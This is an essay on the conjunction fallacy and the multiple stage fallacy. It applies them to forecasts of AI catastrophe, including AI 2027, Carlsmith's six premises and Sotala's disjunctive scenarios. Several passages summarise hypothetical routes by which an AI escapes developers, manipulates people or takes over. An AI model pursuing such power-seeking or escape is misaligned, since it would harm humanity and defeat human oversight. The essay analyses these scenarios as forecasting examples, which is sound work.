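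Research on lying gives this some support. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* (2022) lists the total number of details as a sign of truthfulness. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* (2018) cites meta-analyses in which richness of detail distinguished honest people from liars better than chance. But people don't necessarily use the cue well. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), 43% of observers without special instructions recognised a deceptive interviewee, compared with only 23% of those told to look for detail.

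A reader can check a forecaster's specific claims about the present, and those claims may show that the forecaster knows the subject. But the forecaster hasn't seen the future, so specific claims about what will happen in ten years are mostly evidence of imagination.

Some detailed scenarios are only illustrations. A commenter, Richard, pointed out that most futurists mean that something *like* their story will happen, and that many people can't follow a general warning without an example. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, yet it conveys the danger of reckless experiments. Multiplying the probabilities of its plot points would miss the book's purpose. Richard also admitted that readers may mistake the fictional details for the real claim. A fair critic would ask the scenario's author which details matter and judge only those. The author can't use the vividness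 of the other details as a reason to believe the general claim.

Finally, a claim can have many details and still deserve belief. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2006, when he admitted that his complaint about the number of details in Kurzweil's book would apply equally to a physics textbook. If a textbook makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The book probably contains a mistake, but that is no reason to distrust any particular page. If a conclusion depends on only ten of the claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 99%.

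To reject a forecast, a critic has to find a detail that the conclusion needs and show that that detail lacks support, not just count the details. A critic can also err by splitting a forecast into stages and giving each one too low a probability. Yudkowsky later named this error the multiple stage fallacy.

### How the advice relates to Occam's razor

Yudkowsky tells readers to feel "a stronger emotional impact from Occam's Razor", the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. His example is the die experiment, in which the shorter sequence was the better bet. The razor and the conjunction rule lead to the same choice here because the longer sequence includes the shorter one.

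LessWrong's wiki entry on *Occam's Razor* goes further and overstates the connection by calling the razor "necessitated by the conjunction rule". People mostly use the razor to choose between rival theories, which the conjunction rule can't rank. They also need a way to measure simplicity other than counting words. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein joked that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it, and a word count would favor that explanation over many correct ones.

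In his post *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky measures a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. He takes this measure from Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction. A program of L bits starts with a probability of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the probability, just as a bit of absurdity does.

The theory can then regain probability by fitting the data. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The theory that somebody fixed the coin to produce exactly this sequence fits the result 64 times better than the theory that the coin is fair. But the program has to store the six results, which takes six bits and divides its starting probability by 64, so the two factors cancel out. The theory that a coin always lands heads needs far less storage, and after 20 heads in a row it fits about a million times better than the fair-coin theory.

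The theory behind a forecast may have a record of successful predictions, but the particular events it predicts haven't happened yet, so we can't support them by showing that they fit the data.

Yudkowsky uses this version of the razor in "Decoherence is Simple" to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Critics say the interpretation is extravagant because it implies a vast number of worlds. He replies that the razor applies to what a theory has to specify, and that the worlds follow from equations physicists already use. A gram of hydrogen contains about six hundred billion trillion atoms, and nobody thinks this makes chemistry complicated, although that many separate laws would.

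The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *Occam's Razor* (2016), agrees that nearly everyone prefers simpler theories but doubts that the preference "has anything to recommend it". Someone who shares his doubts can still use most of "Burdensome Details", because the conjunction rule is enough to compare a detailed story with its outcome alone.

In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky extends what he calls "the principle of burdensome details" from deciding what to believe to deciding what to consider. He imagines a detective in a town of a million people who has no clues to a murder but proposes that the police consider a man named Mortimer Snodgrass. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, and the detective has none. Yudkowsky objects even to *discussing* Mortimer, because the police will start to notice whatever fits him. He concludes that each part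 of a claim needs its own justification before anyone spends time on it.

This is a much stronger demand, and it is hard to reconcile with Tarleton's objection. A forecaster who refused to think about an invasion of Poland without prior evidence for one would never discover that it accounted for more than half of the risk. It seems better to consider unsupported scenarios as possible causes, and to require evidence only when someone wants to give one a high probability.

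## Applying the advice to AI risk scenarios and estimates

In the 2006 draft of his chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky warned that added detail can make a danger seem too likely or a safety plan seem too reliable. He suggested that people might pay more for diplomacy to stop China starting a nanotechnological war than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from anyone, though the general defence would be more useful. He compared this to the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and neglecting emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

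Yudkowsky's example of a bad reassurance also concerned nanotechnology. The argument is that nobody needs to worry because a UN commission will develop the technology first and stop it from spreading until a shield exists, the shield will defeat every kind of attack, and this will remain true indefinitely. If the plan needs all of these steps, each one adds a way for it to fail, even though each sounds like extra protection.

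Yudkowsky added that people overestimate the chance that seven events will all happen when each is 90% likely, and underestimate the chance that at least one will happen when each is 10% likely. If the events are independent, the first chance is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and the second is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. So a plan with seven necessary and independent steps, each 90% likely to work, is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

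It matters whether all seven safeguards are necessary. If any one of them is enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the probability that they all fail is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Real safeguards are never fully independent, but someone who attacks a reassurance for having many parts first has to show that it needs them all.

Yudkowsky described human extinction as a disjunction, because any of the risks in the book, or something nobody had foreseen, could cause it. He admitted that this makes for "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

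### Are the routes to an AI catastrophe separate?

In the 2013 LessWrong post *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?*, a materials scientist used the phrase "burdensome details" against AI risk arguments. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for AI that is safe for humanity.) People on the site often described a superintelligent AI taking over with machines that build things atom by atom. The poster thought such machines were less likely than superhuman AI, and suspected that people mentioned them to make the story sound more plausible. An AI could also take over by manipulating people and rigging elections.

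One commenter had always read the nanotechnology as one example of what an AI might invent or exploit, among a dozen others, at least one of which would probably work. The poster and the commenter agree that takeover by any means is at least as likely as takeover by nanotechnology. They disagree about which of the two claims people were making. Someone who rejects the nanotechnology should lower their estimate of a takeover only to the extent that the estimate depended on nanotechnology.

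Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, gave a longer version of the commenter's answer. Sotala accepted that there are "lots of burdensome details" in the usual story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. But an AI might not need to be superintelligent if it was good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. It might not need to escape, because a company could release it for profit or follow its advice so closely that the AI was in charge anyway. It might even cause a catastrophe without trying to take over the world, since Sotala counted anything that killed ten million people as a catastrophe.

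This makes the danger much less dependent on any one story, but the scenarios still involve conjunctions. Sotala builds each example scenario by combining one option for how the AI becomes capable, one for how it gains the freedom to act, and so on. The options within each group are alternatives, but a catastrophe still needs options from several groups.

Shared premises can greatly reduce the chance that at least one of several scenarios happens. Suppose (the figures are invented) that seven routes to catastrophe have a 10% chance each. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 52%. Now suppose that all seven require somebody to build an AI far more capable than people, which has a 20% chance, and that if such an AI is built, each route has an independent 50% chance. Every route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁷), or 19.8%. Adding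 more routes with the same requirement could never raise it above 20%.

If the shared premise instead has a 90% chance of being true, and each route still has a 10% chance overall, the total chance is 51%. So the objection that the routes share a premise is strong only when the premise is doubtful.

People can also cheat with disjunctions. TFD's *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that anyone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. People rarely add up the probabilities, and instead just say that the case is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

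### AI 2027

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In the scenario, the first "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming for AI research better and faster than the best human, arrives in March 2027, and more capable systems follow within months. Chinese spies also steal an AI model, the US president discusses nationalising AI, and officials draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres.

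Many of these details aren't needed for the general warning. If the spies fail, people could still lose control of AI. The sequence of milestones matters much more, because the dates depend on each one arriving soon after the last.

Taylor Lunt (2025) criticized this sequence in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, examining the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast assigns probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30% to four possibilities, in which the step would take human programmers zero, two, five and five years respectively. Lunt could find only intuition behind these numbers, and thought that such a nearly even split showed how little anyone knew. Lunt also distrusted the 193 pages of supporting research, while admitting to not having read them all, because each link in a long chain of reasoning adds uncertainty.

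On 3 September 2025, a commenter under Lunt's post linked to *Conjunction Fallacy*. The commenter thought the best argument against *AI 2027* was that it assumed progress would soon become faster than exponential. They said nobody needed a more detailed argument, because every added detail makes a story "either equally or less probable". Lunt replied that the extra detail was in the justification, not the prediction.

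Lunt was right that "AI will not be superhuman by 2027" is one claim however many reasons someone gives for it, and that it can be true even if some of the reasons are wrong. But the same reply weakens Lunt's complaint about the 193 pages, because they are also justification. Their length is a fault only if the forecast needs every step in them to be correct. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* made a more useful criticism by questioning one assumption the date depends on. The forecasters had extrapolated scores on a test of machine learning engineering using a type of curve based on much earlier models, and the reviewer thought this made March 2027 too early.

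MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) describes the scenario as "unrealistically smooth". The scenario follows the most plausible next step at each point, so it leaves out the unlikely events that interrupt real projects. Adding a few strange events would make the story more typical of how the future goes but less likely to come true.

A numerical example shows how this is possible. Suppose that 20 independent events could each delay AI progress, and that each has a 5% chance of happening. The smooth story, with no delays, has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A story with exactly one particular delay has a probability of 1.9%. The smooth story is therefore the most likely single story, yet there is a 64% chance of at least one delay. MIRI accordingly put loss of control at the end of 2027 in its most likely story, but put the median at around 2030 or 2031.

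The scenario's writers mostly accept this. Lifland told Lunt that *AI 2027* was faster than about 80% of the outcomes he had expected at the time, and that they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer. Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 when they published and had moved to 2029 by the time he replied. Lifland defended the guesswork by saying that nobody has enough data to forecast advanced AI without it. Alexander defended the format by arguing that a concrete scenario provokes people who disagree into writing their own, as Lunt did.

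These are good reasons to write scenarios, but readers can still find the scenarios too convincing. Lunt thought that more disclaimers wouldn't help, because a precise story with research attached looks confident regardless. "Dark Speculation", a November 2025 proposal, would have some people write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely the stories are. This should reduce the influence of an author's attachment to a story. It wouldn't be enough to prevent the conjunction fallacy, because the forecasters in Istanbul committed it with a story about Poland that they hadn't written. The underwriters would also need to estimate the probability of the outcome alone, without the story's details.

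### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made a very different kind of forecast. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument for AI catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

1. By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
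3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% a year later.

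Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, thought Carlsmith's original figure was far too low. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he anticipated the reply that catastrophe only seemed likely to him "because of a conjunction fallacy". He suspected that Carlsmith had committed the opposite error, the multiple stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky had described this error in 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a very small number. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", the phrase Loosemore had used ten years earlier to make a different complaint against him. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination.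 Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%.

### Two real errors

The first error is failing to condition later stages on earlier ones. If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance that the first bean drawn is blue is 1/3. The chance that the first three are all blue is also 1/3, because if the first is blue, the others must be too. Treating the draws as independent would wrongly give 1/27.

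Trump's candidacy was partly an example of this. After he had passed four of the six stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who wins that often is probably much stronger than he first seemed. Yudkowsky thought people find it very hard to imagine being that surprised and to change their other estimates accordingly.

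The example doesn't show that Silver's 2% was badly wrong, though. If the first four stages each had a 50% chance and the last two had a 74% chance together, the overall chance was only 4.6%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the post, allows that a low advance estimate may have been reasonable.

The second error is treating optional stages as required. If an AI can cause a catastrophe without escaping from its developers, multiplying by the probability that it escapes gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. A forecaster has to add the probability of the other routes.

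Yudkowsky also warned that people avoid assigning extreme probabilities. If someone divides an event with a 90% chance into 24 stages, the stages need an average probability of about 99.6% to multiply to 90%. That figure looks absurdly confident, but using 95% instead gives a total of only 29%. A motivated sceptic can therefore make the estimate as low as they like by adding stages.

Commenters under the post objected that the name makes multiplication itself sound like the mistake. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used staged estimates "all the time". Several defended Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of whether cryonics would work Yudkowsky had called an "egregious" example, saying they couldn't find the errors Yudkowsky alleged. One did suggest that Kaufman had conditioned too little on the earlier stages succeeding. If someone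 was frozen and kept frozen for long enough, which was very unlikely by Kaufman's figures, cryonics would probably have become a big and successful industry, and the later stages would be more likely too.

### Did Carlsmith make these errors?

Carlsmith replied to Bensinger that he took the worry seriously but wouldn't stop dividing claims into parts, because an undivided claim can hide how many things have to be true. This is the point of "Burdensome Details". Someone who just says that AI catastrophe is "quite likely" may never have asked whether everything it depends on is also quite likely.

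He had also considered catastrophes outside his premises. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10%. So on his own view, optional stages couldn't explain most of his disagreement with someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

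Conditioning could explain more of it. A person who learns that commercial pressure overcame caution at one stage should expect it to do so again at the next. Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally, but nobody can tell from a figure of 40% whether he updated enough. He didn't claim much precision, and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, contrasts Carlsmith's premises with Soares's view that any of several conditions could cause disaster. It adds that real risks mix conjunctive and disjunctive forms.

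"Catastrophe requires both A and B" means the same as "we are safe if either A or B fails". Switching between the two forms can't change the true probability, but it may well change people's estimates. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland worried that asking about each step towards catastrophe biases readers towards low numbers. He suggested asking instead what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Safety then requires several conditions to hold together, so people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities would push the estimate of risk up. Answering both questions would give a forecaster a useful check.

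### Bentham's Bulldog and the five stages

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and divided their argument into five stages. Even if each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, he wrote, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and at 80% each it is about one in three.

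His own figures were much lower. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the AI down, and 20% that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. That leaves:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple stage fallacy, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argued in 2026 that stating this assumption wasn't enough. His best evidence was a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each stage by general experience. He showed how this can go wrong by dividing survival into years. Someone to whom a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year seems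 reasonable will conclude that it has a 63% chance of killing everyone within a century.

A small failure to update would matter here. Suppose ordinary training has failed to make AI safe. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, so better methods might have a 40% chance of working instead of 70%. The developers may also be careless, which would lower the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%. These invented changes triple the total to 7.8%. But if Bentham's Bulldog had already accounted for this evidence, the correction would count it twice. Harms didn't show that Bentham's Bulldog had overlooked it, and later conceded that he may have read the second stage too narrowly, as covering one training technique when Bentham's Bulldog probably meant ordinary safety methods in general.

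Harms had a stronger argument about missing routes. The five stages leave out people who deliberately use a superintelligent AI to do something terrible, a risk that Bentham's Bulldog himself put at 8%. If the two dangers don't overlap, their combined risk is 10.6%, about four times the figure from the stages. Harms also mentioned that AI could gradually displace people without attacking them.

Bentham's Bulldog's stages are backups, each giving humanity another chance to escape, so only one has to succeed. By contrast, every part of the reassurance in Yudkowsky's 2006 nanotechnology example had to work. A critic therefore can't dismiss the 2.6% estimate as another overly detailed reassurance. To argue for a higher figure, the critic has to show that the backups tend to fail together or that some dangers bypass them.

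### Are Yudkowsky's two warnings consistent?

In 2007 Yudkowsky told readers to count every added detail against a prediction. In 2016 he told them not to make a prediction look improbable by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. The two warnings are consistent because the first is about a whole story and the second is about its outcome. Multiplying the stages' conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole story. The outcome is at least as likely as the story and may be far likelier, so the product is only a minimum for the outcome's probability.

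Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that he had "never used this style of reasoning", but in *Burdensome Details* he added bits of absurdity for Reagan's two policies, which is the same as multiplying probabilities. He also did not make the second figure conditional on the first, which was a mistake by his later standard.

His two claims about psychology are also compatible. People may overrate a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, yet arrive at too low a probability when they judge many stages separately and multiply. The evidence for the first claim is much better, since it includes experiments on students, doctors and forecasters. For the second, Yudkowsky offered Silver's forecast, Kaufman's estimate and his own impression that people's probabilities drift towards the middle.

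A pessimist could easily use these warnings only against optimists, calling their estimates multiple stage fallacies and their plans burdensome conjunctions, but pessimists multiply stages too. They commonly argue that dozens of things will change when AI becomes more capable than people, and that developers would have to anticipate every one correctly on the first attempt. If there were 24 independent problems and developers had a 95% chance of solving each, they would solve them all only 29% of the time. But if one good method solves most of the problems, their chances are much better, for the same reason that you can infer the colour of the rest from the first blue jelly bean.
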